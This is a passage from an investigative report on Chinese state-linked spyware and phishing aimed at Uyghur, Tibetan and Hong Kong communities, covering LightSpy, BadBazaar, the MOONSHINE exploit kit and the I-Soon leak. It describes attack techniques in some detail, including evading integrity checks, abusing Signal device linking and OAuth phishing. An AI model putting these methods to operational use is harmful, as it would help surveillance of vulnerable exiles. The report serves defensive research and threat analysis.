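The rule also makes future cases harder to trace. Google could connect the Hong Kong exploit to Pangu Lab because the researchers had presented it publicly. If a Chinese researcher now finds a similar flaw and reports it as required, outsiders may learn of it only when someone detects an attack that uses it.

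### The Tianfu Cup returns

The contests also became more secretive. In 2021 the Tianfu Cup still paid out $1.9 million for exploits against products including iOS, Chrome and Windows. By 2023 its focus had moved to Chinese products, as part of a wider effort to replace foreign technology, and it did not take place in 2024 or 2025.

The Tianfu Cup was held again on 29 and 30 January 2026. The Ministry of Public Security now organises it, according to the research firm Natto Thoughts, cited in Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. The iPhone 17 was reportedly among the targets, and the organisers published no results. VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* puts the total prize money at one million yuan, about $140,000.

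That is less than Zhao alone won in 2018, and far below the millions of dollars an iPhone chain can sell for on the open market. Perhaps contestants have other reasons to take part, such as a good relationship with the police. The best exploits may also reach the state by other routes, in which case the contest matters less than its history suggests.

### Who gets the exploits first

In most of these cases, somebody else knew about the flaw before the hackers used it on a Uyghur or Hong Kong website. The delay was at most nine weeks for Zhao's kernel exploit, if the hackers used it before Apple's fix. It was about four months from Pangu Lab's first talk to Google's discovery in Hong Kong, and about six months from Apple's fix to the INSOMNIA attacks. Several of the Android exploits sent to Tibetans in 2018 and 2019 also fit this pattern, because they were copied from published code. The main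 exception is Chain 4, whose two flaws were still zero-days when Google found it.

Zhao had already shown at the contest that Chaos worked on an updated iPhone, so whoever received it afterwards did not need to use it on Uyghurs to find that out. This fits poorly with the idea that hackers first develop exploits on these communities. Hackers can also practise at contests, without any victims. Cary and Benincasa, who analysed more than 120 hacking contests held in China since 2004, describe them as a way for professionals to keep their skills fresh. In *From World Champions to State Assets*, Benincasa (2024) argues that China relies on a fairly small group of elite civilian hackers to find flaws. If so, these hackers may be largely separate from the people who watch Uyghurs.

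Attacking real targets can still give operators experience that a contest can't, so they may be using the diasporas to practise running operations, even if the exploits come from elsewhere.

A simpler reason to use a contest exploit on a whole community is that it will soon stop working, so there is little to gain from keeping it secret. Once Zhao had demonstrated Chaos and Apple had received Azad's report, a fix was only a matter of time. However likely a watering hole was to expose the exploit, the hackers could lose only the weeks left before the fix. With nine weeks left, they risked little by using it on everyone who visited a Uyghur news site. They would have risked far more with an exploit that might otherwise have lasted three years. On this view, hackers use exploits on these communities when the exploits are about to expire or already have, which is nearly the opposite of using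 the communities as a proving ground.

The argument is weaker for chain 4, whose flaws had no known expiry date. It also doesn't rule out other victims, because whoever held Zhao's exploit that winter could have sent it to a few people elsewhere in tailored links that nobody noticed.

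## 2020 to 2026: LightSpy, from Hong Kong news links to a spyware product

Hackers can keep using an implant after the exploits that installed it stop working. Researchers first reported LightSpy, an iPhone implant, in Hong Kong in early 2020, and its developers were still working on it in 2026. By then they had versions for Macs, Windows computers and routers, and someone in China appeared to be selling it. LightSpy's history should show whether spyware first seen against these communities later reaches other people.

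### News links on Hong Kong forums

In early 2020, newly registered accounts posted links on four forums popular in Hong Kong. The headlines were sexual, sensational or about COVID-19, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#COVID19 News Links Hijacked With iOS Spyware*. Anyone who followed a link saw a genuine local news story while a hidden frame on the same page loaded exploits. POISON CARP had used a similar trick on Tibetans. The Japanese security firm Trend Micro described the attack in *Operation Poisoned News* (2020). Kaspersky, which also investigated the attack, dates the discovery to 10 January 2020 in Securelist's *iOS exploit chain deploys LightSpy feature-rich malware*.

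The attackers built their own pages around stories from news sites and posted links to them on forums that Hong Kongers read. Both firms called this a watering hole, but the attackers apparently didn't hack the news sites, so it was closer to a one-click attack on everyone who read the forums.

Gamazo Sanchez, Wu and colleagues report in *Take care, spyware is slipping into your phones through Operation Poisoned News* that the exploits worked on iOS 12.1 to 12.2 and on models up to the iPhone X. Those versions were more than six months out of date by January 2020, so people who had updated their phones were safe from them. In the same month, Evil Eye was attacking the next versions, iOS 12.3 to 12.3.2, through Uyghur websites. The iPhone X was also the last model before the chip protection that stopped all five of the 2019 chains. Both campaigns were using old exploits on people who hadn't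 updated, but this doesn't show that they had a common supplier.

In *Op Poisoned News Targets Hong Kong Users with Malware in Mobile News*, Trend Micro thought the attackers wanted to infect as many phones as possible rather than target particular people. They may not have reached many, as the security company Strobes lists only dozens of recorded visits from Hong Kong and a couple from Macau in its profile of the group.

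Trend Micro also found a similar campaign against Android users in 2019. Someone had posted links to what looked like legitimate apps on public Telegram channels about Hong Kong. The apps contained spyware that Trend Micro named dmsSpy, which stole contacts, text messages and information about the phone. Victims had to install the spyware themselves, as with the fake protest app of 2014.

### How the modules work

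Cao, Chen and colleagues analyzed the iPhone attack in *Operation Poisoned News*. As in some of the 2019 chains, the attackers used a browser exploit followed by a kernel exploit. They then installed a small loader, which started a control program called "light".

The control program manages a set of modules, each with its own job and command number. Number 11000, for example, is the module that collects basic information about the phone. In the later Mac version, the loader fetches each module in encrypted form from the operators' server, decrypts it and runs it, according to Arctic Wolf's *LightSpy Returns*, which BlackBerry first published in April 2024.

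This design lets the attackers add functions to an infected phone without exploiting it again. They can also install only the modules they need on each phone, so a researcher who finds one infected phone may not see everything the spyware can do. And a seller can offer different customers different sets of modules.

The table combines the functions SecurityWeek listed for the 2020 iPhone version with those in Arctic Wolf's report, so no single version necessarily had all of them.

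| What the modules collect or do | What the operators can learn or do with it |
|---|---|
| Precise location | Where the victim is |
| Contacts, text messages and call history | Whom the victim talks to |
| Files from Telegram, QQ and WeChat | What they say to each other |
| WeChat Pay history | Whom the victim pays |
| Safari and Chrome history | Which pages the victim reads, and when |
| Keychain | Passwords for the victim's accounts |
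| Past Wi-Fi networks and devices on the current one | Where the phone has been, and what else they could attack nearby |
| Sound recording, including during internet calls | What people say on the phone or near it |
| Camera | What is in front of the device |
| Shell commands | Nearly anything else on the device |

The apps LightSpy targeted suggest that its developers also meant to spy on people in mainland China, or originally built it for that purpose. QQ and WeChat are mainland Chinese apps, and WeChat Pay is mainly useful to people with money in China. Hong Kong's protesters had relied heavily on Telegram, so a team building spyware only for Hong Kong would probably have spent less effort on QQ.

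Strobes rates the operators as having low to middling skill, but calls the implant "exhaustively functional". The 2019 attacks, by contrast, used excellent exploits and a crude implant. The LightSpy operators may have bought their implant, which would fit what Arctic Wolf reported six years later.

### Macs, Windows and the newer iPhone version

BlackBerry reported in April 2024 that LightSpy had returned after a break of several months and was targeting people in southern Asia, probably in India. It described the samples as iPhone spyware, but they were for Macs, according to a later correction at the top of Arctic Wolf's copy of the report. The mistake is understandable because the developer left a file path in the loader that includes a folder called "znf_ios". The Mac version had grown out of the phone version. Candid.Technology noted that its system-information module leaves out the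 phone and SIM card identifiers, which a Mac doesn't have.

The correction weakens the case for Indian victims. BlackBerry's evidence was that someone in India had uploaded samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, and that Apple had recently warned users in India about spyware attacks. But a researcher could have uploaded the samples. Apple's warning matters less if the samples were for Macs, because it seemed connected to them when they were thought to be iPhone spyware. LightSpy may well have had victims in India, but BlackBerry's report doesn't identify any.

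Also in 2024, the Dutch security firm ThreatFabric described a newer iPhone version with more than a dozen new modules, many of them destructive (SecurityWeek, *Recent Version of LightSpy iOS Malware Packs Destructive Capabilities*). Antipov (2026), in *Купи шпиона по подписке*, pointed out that by 2026 the spyware could erase all the data on a device, which could help the operators destroy evidence. Wiping a phone alerts its owner, so it makes most sense at the end of an operation. Such wiping may also be one reason researchers know so little about LightSpy's victims.

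The newer version still relied on old exploits. GBHackers reported that the attackers used publicly known flaws and jailbreak kits, and had signed the core of the spyware with the same certificate as the kits. They got into the phone through a browser flaw that Apple had fixed in iOS 13.5, in 2020. The servers ThreatFabric studied were active until October 2022, by which time anyone who had installed the previous two years' updates would have been safe from that exploit.

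By the time researchers found the two iPhone versions of LightSpy, Apple had already fixed the flaws they exploited. The attackers may have used some of the exploits earlier, as zero-days, but nobody has reported this. LightSpy therefore provides little evidence about whether new exploits appear first against these communities.

BlackBerry also connected LightSpy's operators to DeepData, a modular spyware program for Windows, according to SecurityWeek's *LightSpy Spyware Operation Expands to Windows*. In February 2025, *LightSpy Expands Command List to Include Social Media Platforms* reported that LightSpy could now also collect data from Facebook and Instagram, and that it worked on Linux and routers. China blocks both platforms on the mainland but not in Hong Kong, so this addition is probably most useful for watching people outside the mainland, although some people on the mainland use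 Facebook through a VPN.

### Lotus Blossom, APT41 or several customers

Researchers have proposed two Chinese groups as the users of LightSpy. In 2020, Kaspersky temporarily named the attackers TwoSail Junk and was trying to connect them to Lotus Blossom, an older Chinese-speaking group also called Spring Dragon, according to a copy of Kaspersky's text posted on MalwareTips. It had noticed known malware contacting related servers, but called this only "hints".

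Other researchers had earlier linked LightSpy to APT41, a Chinese group known for both espionage and theft for profit. According to Candid.Technology, the researchers who examined the Mac attacks could not say for certain who was behind them. They had newer samples and still did not confirm the link, which is a good reason for caution.

The evidence for Chinese developers is better. BlackBerry found Chinese comments in the code, and the operators' login page displayed a Chinese error message after a wrong password. Somebody could have planted these clues, but the targets in Hong Kong and the interest in WeChat and QQ also suggest Chinese developers.

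If the developers sold LightSpy to several customers, Lotus Blossom and APT41 could both have used it. Identifying one customer would then not help identify the others, and whoever attacked Hong Kongers in 2020 would not necessarily be behind every later LightSpy infection.

### What Arctic Wolf found in 2026

In August 2026, Dmitry Bestuzhev and Dmitry Melikov of the American security firm Arctic Wolf presented a new investigation at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Bestuzhev had also contributed to the 2024 BlackBerry report. Ticong (2026) reports in *China-Linked Surveillance Platform Spans at Least 117 Servers, Targets Routers* that they started with one known LightSpy server in Beijing.

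The researchers found the other servers through certificates, the digital documents a server presents when it sets up an encrypted connection. LightSpy's operators had used certificates with the same unusual features on many servers, so the researchers could search for others that matched. *Tracking LightSpy* had used the same method before. Certificates also helped the operators hide. BlackBerry found that the Mac version accepted only the certificate it expected, so it would not connect to its server if a company was inspecting the network's traffic.

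Bestuzhev and Melikov counted at least 117 servers, 33 of them in China. Some of the code and server registrations dated from 2026. They also confirmed infections on two MikroTik routers, one in South Africa and one in the Czech Republic.

An infected router puts every device that uses it at risk. The operators can read the stored Wi-Fi passwords, send traffic through their own server and change the DNS settings, which determine which server a device contacts for a web address. They could use this access to send a visitor to a malicious page without hacking the website she wanted to read. Encrypted websites offer some protection, because the browser should warn her if the server that answers can't prove its identity. Replacing her phone would leave the router infected, and Ticong notes that a company's security team could miss such an infection on a remote worker's router if the team checked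 only the laptop and phone.

The operators' control panel included billing, demonstration access and separate settings for each customer, which a single spy agency wouldn't need. Antipov added that LightSpy had its own branding and price plans, and that its customers in China included businesses, government agencies, military organisations and educational institutions. Bestuzhev and Melikov concluded that LightSpy was a surveillance product rather than a tool made for one operator.

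ThreatFabric had interpreted similar evidence differently. According to GBHackers, it thought the servers it had studied might be for demonstrations, but it did not think anyone was renting out the spyware. The business may have changed after 2022, or ThreatFabric may have seen too little of it. Antipov's list of customers is more important evidence than a billing page, which alone would show only that the developers hoped for customers. The list doesn't show what the customers bought or whom they spied on.

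### The company in Shenzhen

According to Ticong, the researchers traced LightSpy's development to a small private software company in Shenzhen. If they are right, LightSpy's maker is a private contractor, as I-Soon was.

A food order helped to expose the people behind LightSpy. WinFuture's *Spionage-Software LightSpy* (2026) reports that an operator used the spyware's control panel to order from KFC, giving a real name and the office address. SC Media also describes a personal order with a real name and office address, but both outlets took the story from TechCrunch, so they don't confirm each other. WinFuture adds that investigators matched the panel's internet address to the delivery details. This is doubtful, since neither of the other accounts mentions it and the researchers would have needed the details of the order.

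Antipov writes that Arctic Wolf could not identify LightSpy's organisers but connected them to the Chinese state. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rest, since the researchers could know which company wrote the code, and even one employee's name, without knowing who directed or paid for the work. Arctic Wolf was in talks with the US Department of Homeland Security and planned to give its data to the FBI.

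### Thirteen countries and no named victims

It is unclear whether LightSpy has victims in all of the 13 or more countries reported. Ticong writes that the researchers had identified LightSpy in more than 13 countries, which could include countries that only host a server. Antipov writes that it is in use in at least 13, and WinFuture refers to targets in 13, with activity in Europe and the United States. Operators can rent servers almost anywhere, so a server in a country doesn't mean that anyone there is a victim.

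WinFuture and SC Media connect the router attacks to several NATO countries, but of the two confirmed infections, only the Czech one was in a NATO country. The routers' owners may not have been targets. According to Antipov, the operators used some infected routers to intercept and forward data, so they may have chosen these two just because they were easy to infect.

No account of the 2026 investigation gives a victim's name, employer or profession, so no LightSpy victim is known to have worked at a technology company or an AI laboratory. Some of the American targets could have worked in technology, but nobody has published anything about them except their country.

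### Whether Hong Kong came first

Hong Kongers were LightSpy's first known targets, and the spyware was later used in more countries and on more kinds of devices. The published dates suggest that Hong Kong was a proving ground, but they don't establish it. LightSpy had been active since at least 2018, according to Ticong, and nobody has reported whom its operators were watching before the Hong Kong campaigns.

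The 2020 attack was also likely to be the first that researchers noticed, because the attackers posted links on public forums, where anyone could open them, including security researchers. Earlier, more careful attacks may have gone unnoticed. If a customer had sent LightSpy to five people in 2018, for example, it could easily have stayed secret.

The Hong Kong forum campaign may still have helped the developers improve LightSpy. Spyware companies learn from their customers' problems, and the campaign would have shown how the implant behaved on many different phones. But no one has published a bug report, message or code change that connects a later improvement to the campaign. The QQ and WeChat modules also suggest that the developers had other targets in mind by 2020.

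LightSpy's growth looks more like that of an ordinary software business. The developers kept one core program, added modules and support for new devices, and looked for more buyers. The Hong Kong operators could have been one customer among several, with their own reasons for watching the city in the months after the 2019 protests.

A customer who already has LightSpy for another purpose could use it on a technology employee's phone, whether or not anyone had tried it on Hong Kongers first. The customer wouldn't need to develop a new implant, but would still need a way to install this one. The known iPhone exploits would fail on an up-to-date phone, so the customer would have to find a better exploit, get hold of the phone or go through the employee's home router.

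## 2020 to 2026: fake apps, a shared Android exploit kit and phishing

In most of the phone attacks on Uyghurs and Tibetans that researchers have documented since 2020, hackers persuaded the target to install spyware instead of using an exploit to install it. In 2025 and 2026, several of the best-documented campaigns targeted email accounts or Windows computers instead of phones.

### Working apps with spyware inside

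Lookout's *Multiyear Surveillance Campaigns Discovered Targeting Uyghurs* (2020) described four Android spyware programs: SilkBean, DoubleAgent, CarbonSteal and GoldenEagle. Hackers had hidden many copies in real apps, including ones for a Uyghur music service and a shopping site. Trojanised apps like these do everything users expect, so users have no reason to delete them.

Lookout traced the activity back to 2013, so hackers were using trojanised apps years before the iPhone chains, which never replaced them. Lookout saw far more samples after China began its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014 and passed new security laws in 2015. The apps' languages and subjects suggested targets in at least 14 countries, 12 of them on an official Chinese list of 26 "sensitive countries". The developers' work seems to have tracked the crackdown in Xinjiang, as one would expect if their customers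 wanted the information itself.

These apps were not in Google's store. The hackers probably spread them through phishing and imitation app stores. Volexity pointed out in 2023 that many official apps have no Uyghur or Tibetan version, so speakers of these languages are used to getting apps elsewhere.

In November 2022, Lookout reported another Android program, BadBazaar, which shared infrastructure with the 2020 tools. *Uyghur-language Apps Riddled with China-linked Spyware, Cybersecurity Firm Says*, an article by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, cites research suggesting that spyware affected nearly a third of the Uyghur-language Android apps people were sharing on social media or downloading. It also notes that Chinese authorities can treat using a VPN or a religious app as "pre-criminal" behaviour and detain people for it. BadBazaar can list the apps on a phone, so it could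 put a user in Xinjiang at risk of detention even before anyone read her messages.

### Evil Eye on Facebook

In March 2021, Facebook blocked the malicious web addresses that Evil Eye was sending to Uyghurs and removed the group's accounts, about 100 according to Boise State Public Radio (2021). The Japan Times (2021) reported fewer than 500 targets, mostly people from Xinjiang living in countries such as Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United States. Facebook could count only people it could connect with the group, so this figure may leave out people who came across an infected website on their own. That may be part of why the operation looks much smaller than the one in 2019, when the infected websites had thousands of visits a week.

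The hackers had also become more selective. According to Facebook, they sent the INSOMNIA implant to an iPhone only after checking the visitor's IP address, operating system, browser, country and language. Google had found no such selection on the 2019 sites. Such checks make it harder for researchers to obtain the exploit.

Evil Eye ran imitation Android app stores that offered a Uyghur keyboard, a prayer app and a dictionary, all containing spyware. Facebook found that two Chinese companies, Beijing Best United Technology and Dalian 9Rush Technology, had developed some of the group's Android malware. It thought they were probably part of a large network of suppliers, but did not say who had hired the group.

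Such suppliers make it harder to tell groups apart. POISON CARP used malware from some of the same suppliers, but Facebook considered it a separate group. Evil Eye's fake apps also contained PluginPhantom, a program that Lookout had listed in 2020 as a tool of hackers connected to APT15, a Chinese group known for attacks on desktop computers.

### Communities built around an app

By 2023 Volexity was calling Evil Eye "EvilBamboo" and had found it using three families of Android spyware.

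| Spyware | Apps that carried it | Known targets | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadBazaar | Versions of WhatsApp, the map app AlpineQuest, the caller-identification app Whoscall | Uyghurs, Tibetans, Taiwanese and others | A newer version forwards text messages as they arrive, possibly to catch login codes |
| BadSignal | Signal Plus and FlyGram, altered versions of Signal and Telegram | Uyghurs | The Signal version secretly links the operator's device to the victim's account |
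| BadSolar | Tibetan prayer apps and dictionaries | Tibetans | Its second stage is based on AndroRAT, a free remote-control program |

BadSignal gets around Signal's encryption by misusing a feature that lets people read their messages on a second device. Once the operator's device is linked to the account, Signal also sends new messages to it.

To make the apps look trustworthy, the hackers built websites for them, made a promotional video and ran Telegram groups where members could download the latest versions. One group, "tibetanphone", apparently imitated a real YouTube channel that Tibetans used. The group had 628 subscribers, and Volexity counted more than 120 infected apps shared there since November 2020. On Reddit, a user called "tenzinnima" advertised a channel about a Tibetan translation of AlpineQuest, and another, "kimeOmar", replied with praise. Volexity linked both accounts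 to the hackers.

That channel had 25 subscribers, while the largest, for altered versions of WhatsApp, had 4,917. These counts don't measure how many phones the hackers infected, since some subscribers may never have installed an app and others may have been the hackers' own accounts.

Some of the apps also got into official stores. SC Media's *Trojanized Android messaging apps used for BadBazaar spyware distribution* reports that Google's and Samsung's stores carried the fake Signal and Telegram apps, and that most affected users were in the United States, Germany and Poland. An iPhone app called TibetOne appeared in Apple's store in December 2021. It was no longer available for Volexity to examine, but Volexity thought it was probably malicious because every Android app in the same Telegram group was malicious. Apps from Apple's store run in a sandbox, so TibetOne would have had much less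 access than the 2019 implant.

By January 2023, the hackers were also offering a pirated copy of Whoscall, infected with BadBazaar, on a Taiwanese forum. The main thread had more than 100,000 views. This is a documented case of phone spyware reaching a wider public after researchers had reported its use against Uyghurs. However, the first known Taiwanese post came only about two months after Lookout's report, and Beijing has its own reasons for watching Taiwan. Some people who saw the thread may have worked in Taiwan's technology industry, but nobody has reported an infected employee.

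In April 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand and the United States jointly warned about BadBazaar and MOONSHINE. NCSC's *BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE* (2025) names people connected with Taiwanese independence, Tibet, the Uyghurs, democracy movements or the Falun Gong spiritual movement as most at risk. It adds that the hackers spread the apps so indiscriminately that other people could be infected too. The accompanying list of fake apps includes a Uyghur Quran and a Tibetan divination app, but also Adobe Acrobat, Skype and the money-transfer app Wise.

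### MOONSHINE, from link to implant

NCSC's *BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE technical analysis and mitigations* distinguishes the MOONSHINE spyware, which the victim installs as a fake app, from the MOONSHINE exploit kit, which attacks through a link. The two share some code.

The spyware sends its operators a score based on the permissions the victim has granted. Their control panel also has columns for access to contacts, location, calls and text messages. The operators can now see in advance what data they can collect from each phone, whereas in 2019 they had to find out by trying.

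The exploit kit is the main exception to the move away from exploits. Its operators left one server open, which exposed their tools and logs. Trend Micro's *MOONSHINE Exploit Kit and DarkNimbus Backdoor Enabling Earth Minotaur’s Multi-Platform Attacks* (December 2024) used this material to reconstruct how a group it calls Earth Minotaur attacks Android phones.

An operator creates a link on the server. The link contains the address of a real web page, a label for tracking the attack and an expiry time, after which the server stops sending exploits. The operator then sends the link in a chat under a false identity. When the target taps it, the server checks which app and browser version she is using. If the kit has no exploit for them, she usually just sees the real page.

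Many chat apps open links in a built-in browser with its own engine, the software that displays web pages. The engine is often a copy of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, or Tencent's version of it. Updating Chrome doesn't update these copies, so an app can keep an old flaw for years. Some apps also leave the engine's sandbox off, so the kit still needs no sandbox escape.

If Tencent's engine is too new for the exploits, the server can show a page claiming the engine is out of date. The "upgrade" it offers is an older version with known flaws. Once the victim installs it, the kit attacks again.

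After a successful exploit in WeChat, the kit replaces the app's browser component with an infected copy. It also empties the files that WeChat uses to check whether anyone has changed the component. The server then sends the victim to the real page, so the link appears to work normally.

The infected component contains an implant called DarkNimbus, which its developers have been updating since 2018. It can collect contacts, call history, text messages and the phone's location, record calls and take photos. It can also read chats by misusing Android's Accessibility Service, which lets software read the text on the screen to help people with disabilities. This allows DarkNimbus to copy a conversation as the victim reads it, whatever encryption the app uses. The full version can steal chats from apps such as Skype, WhatsApp and Telegram, but the version delivered through MOONSHINE steals them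 only from WeChat.

From the logs, many targets appear to have been in China. One set of links imitated government announcements, travel information and news about COVID-19 or religion, and most of the people who opened them had Chinese IP addresses. Another set led to videos of Tibetan or Uyghur music and dance. People in several countries opened these links at the same time, so Trend Micro suspected the operators had posted them in group chats.

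The exploits were old. The version of the kit that Citizen Lab described in 2019 already targeted seven of the eight flaws on the kit's list, and the eighth dated from 2020. Trend Micro believed that an exploit for a 2023 flaw, which Cisco researchers had seen in attacks on WeChat, also belonged to the kit. But the developers mainly kept an existing product working by finding apps that were still vulnerable. The kit is therefore poor evidence that new Android exploits are used first against Uyghurs and Tibetans.

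### Who else uses the kit

Trend Micro had identified at least 55 MOONSHINE servers by 2024. It concluded that several groups shared the kit, including Earth Minotaur, POISON CARP and UNC5221. It found no link between Earth Minotaur and POISON CARP beyond the kit and their similar targets.

In December 2023, UNC5221 used the domain symantke.com while exploiting a zero-day in products from Ivanti, which sells remote-access equipment to companies. A month earlier, a MOONSHINE server had been running on a subdomain of that domain. The same people probably controlled the domain in both months, which suggests that UNC5221 also ran the MOONSHINE server.

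The evidence is only one domain, and nobody has published a list of the people who received links from that server, so they may have been Uyghurs, Tibetans or somebody else. The Ivanti attack was on network equipment, so it doesn't show that UNC5221 used MOONSHINE on company employees' phones.

While looking for the people behind the kit, the intelligence agencies found that a DarkNimbus control domain also appeared on servers whose login pages had titles such as "DKNS Android Remote Forensic System" and "UPSEC Key Person Data Restoration System". These sound like products for the police. The newsletter Intelligence Online identified UPSEC as the company Sichuan Dianke Network Security Technology, but the agencies had not verified this.

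NCSC also traced the registration records of BadBazaar's domains to email addresses used to register imitations of the International Atomic Energy Agency's website and of an undersea defence trade event. Some of BadBazaar's domains also resembled those of an older campaign that had apparently targeted the arms maker BAE Systems. But two of the main email addresses had also registered many harmless domains, so NCSC thought a supplier might be buying domains and setting up servers for the hackers. If so, the hackers targeting Uyghurs and those targeting defence companies might share a supplier but have no other connection.

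### Passwords instead of exploits

In March 2025, senior members of the World Uyghur Congress received an email, supposedly from a partner organisation, asking them to test a Uyghur text editor. A developer known to members of the Congress had written the real program, UyghurEditPP, but the copy behind the link contained Windows malware. Citizen Lab described the malware as not particularly advanced. The hackers had put far more effort into understanding their targets than into the code, and Citizen Lab found that they had registered web addresses imitating the developer's name as early as May 2024.

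The emails went to spam folders. The members noticed them only because Google had recently warned them about government-backed attacks on their accounts.

Phishing for passwords needs even less technical skill. In May 2026, Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* described two groups, GLITTER CARP and SEQUIN CARP, that tried to get into the email accounts of exiled activists and of journalists who write about them. Citizen Lab carried out the study with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), whose staff were among the targets.

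The GLITTER CARP case began in April 2025, when Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur activist in Canada, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from a well-known Uyghur film director. A follow-up email invited Tohti to preview a documentary. Tohti checked that the film company existed and clicked the link, but became suspicious when the page asked for a Google password. A fake security alert followed in Traditional Chinese, which Tohti doesn't read.

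Citizen Lab used these messages to identify more than 100 domains and dozens of targets over nine months. Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist living in Britain, received at least 13 phishing emails in one month. Another phishing email went to the director of TibCERT. Many of the emails contained an invisible image that let the hackers see when someone had opened the message. The websites hosting these images usually displayed a copied blog post with a recipe for a Spanish cocktail.

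SEQUIN CARP used OAuth, as Evil Eye and POISON CARP had in 2019. Its main target was Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated an ICIJ investigation into China's pursuit of its critics abroad. The hackers posed as a court official who had fled to Japan, and probably ran an account on X in the official's name to support the story. Their link led to a real Google page that would have given them full access to Alecci's Gmail, even after a password change. Alecci asked several times for another way to see the documents, and three weeks after the last request the hackers sent a second link that worked the same way.

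Citizen Lab took this as a sign that SEQUIN CARP had few methods and a limited budget. It was highly confident that both groups were connected to the Chinese government, and moderately confident that they were private contractors.

The security firm Proofpoint saw GLITTER CARP's infrastructure in phishing attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry in November 2024 and March 2025. A second group, which sent malware under the name Amelia Chavez, attacked both the chip industry and Uyghur and Tibetan organisations. This is good evidence that the same people, or at least closely coordinated ones, work on both kinds of target, which bears directly on the proving-ground question.

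In this case, however, the first reported attacks were on technology companies. The earliest GLITTER CARP attack on an activist in Citizen Lab's account dates from April 2025, five months after Proofpoint's first case of an attack on a technology company. Earlier attacks on activists may have gone unreported, since some of the domains were already in use in October 2024. But nothing suggests that the hackers practised on exiles before moving on to chip companies. They seem to have used the same phishing pages for whichever contract they were working on.

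### A Tibetan website in July 2026

TibCERT's *His Holiness The Dalai Lama's 91st Birthday*, published on 7 October 2026, describes two campaigns around the birthday on 6 July. In one, a watering hole attack, hackers broke into a website that Tibetans use and added a script to 18 posts in several languages. Some posts were recent and others dated back as far as 2011, so the hackers could also reach people who found old articles through a search engine.

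The script collected information about each visitor's browser and network. It then offered some Windows users a file called video.zip. The malware infected the computer only if the visitor downloaded the file, unpacked it and opened a shortcut disguised as a video. It could take screenshots, browse files and let the hackers run commands.

TibCERT documented infections only on Windows. The hackers also collected details about any iPhone or Android phone that opened the page, but TibCERT reported no exploit or download for phones. As in 2019, the hackers had taken over a website their targets trusted, but this time they needed the visitor to open a file.

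The other campaign used emails about the birthday and other Tibetan news to spread Windows malware called LOTUSLITE. TibCERT attributed it to Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-linked group. In April, before TibCERT saw this campaign, the security firm Acronis reported variants of the same malware in attacks apparently aimed at Indian banks and at diplomatic circles in South Korea and the United States. GLITTER CARP's first reported targets were also outside the diaspora.

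### Why researchers see fewer iPhone exploits

Better phone security is part of the explanation. The chip protection in newer iPhones stopped the 2019 chains, and the iPhone exploits that researchers caught in 2020 failed on updated phones. If exploits have become more expensive, attackers have more reason to save them for targets worth the price, perhaps including engineers at AI laboratories. They would then use an exploit against Uyghurs late, as they apparently did with the one from the Tianfu Cup, or never, which doesn't fit the idea that they test new exploits on Uyghurs first.

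But phone security can't explain everything. Hackers were already sending trojanised apps in 2013, when iPhones and Android phones were easier to break into. MOONSHINE also shows that attackers can still exploit old flaws on Android as long as chat apps keep using outdated browser engines.

Cheaper methods may be good enough. A trojanised keyboard can collect much of what an exploit chain would, from people who need a keyboard in their own language. A stolen Gmail login gives access to years of correspondence, whatever phone the victim uses and however up to date it is. Check Point Research found that Scarlet Mimic kept using its crude Android program for seven years. Contractors who work for low prices also have little reason to use a zero-day when a fake login page can do the job.

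On this view, the hackers get practice in impersonating people, running fake communities and managing stolen accounts, but learn little about breaking into phones. They could use those skills against a technology company's staff, and GLITTER CARP apparently used the same infrastructure against both activists and the chip industry.

Exploits may also still be in use without researchers seeing them. Volexity found a page on a fake Tibetan news site that loaded a profiling script and tried to fetch something from a second address, which did not respond. Later versions of the script identified particular Apple devices. Volexity suspected that the hackers used the script to compile a list of suitable visitors and sent exploits only to them. Another page linked to an address that resembled those the group had used for IronSquirrel, though Volexity had little confidence in this match. *Ongoing EvilEye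 Campaigns Targeting CCP Adversaries*, Rascagneres's summary of a talk on the same research, says that the group created its fake websites to help it exploit visitors.

The methods described above would hide such attacks well. MOONSHINE's links expire, and a researcher who opens a link a week late, or from the wrong country, may see only an ordinary web page. The operators behind the fake text editor could hold back further tools until they had checked whose computer they had infected, and Citizen Lab never obtained any of those tools. Researchers could therefore have reported fewer exploits even if the hackers were using as many as before.

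If that is what happened, the published record can't rule out that hackers used these communities to test exploits. But sending an exploit to only a few chosen visitors would also make the communities less useful for testing, because the hackers would learn less about how it behaves on different phones.

The evidence best supports the view that cheaper methods suffice, because researchers have repeatedly seen hackers choose them, including against companies. Undetected exploits remain plausible, especially on iPhones, where Volexity found the profiling script but nothing that it delivered. Researchers would have to examine the phones of people who visited these sites during the attacks to find out.

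## 2024 to 2026: the I-Soon leak and iPhone exploit kits that changed hands

Attackers can turn phone exploits, and the skill to use them, from one set of targets to another in at least two ways. A company that hacks exiles for one customer can reuse its tools and skills for the next, or an unrelated attacker can buy, steal or copy the code. Files leaked from the contractor I-Soon show how the first might work, and the second has happened with two iPhone exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword.

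### What the leak contained

In mid-February 2024, an anonymous user published more than 500 internal files from I-Soon (Anxun Information Technology) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included sales brochures, product manuals, lists of contracts and targets, and employees' chats. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) describes the leak as almost certainly genuine, partly because two employees had confirmed it to the Associated Press.

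I-Soon had 159 employees, and all of its technical staff worked in Chengdu, in southwestern China. Its customers were the police, the civilian intelligence service and the military. The police hired it to watch people in China and to hack foreign governments and phone companies. The foreign hacking surprised analysts who had assumed that the intelligence service ordered such work.

The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) reports that rival companies competed for government contracts by promising ever deeper access. Global Security Mag's *Unmasking I-Soon*, which carries an analysis by the security firm SentinelOne, reports that employees complained about low pay and that the company bid for low-value hacking jobs. Some of the leaked target lists name the client who requested them.

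The French security firm HarfangLab concluded that contractors like I-Soon may break into a victim first and then look for a client who wants the data. I-Soon could in principle have picked Tibetan targets itself, but it would have done so in the hope of selling what it stole, not just for practice. It did try to sell a platform that it demonstrated using stolen Tibetan email.

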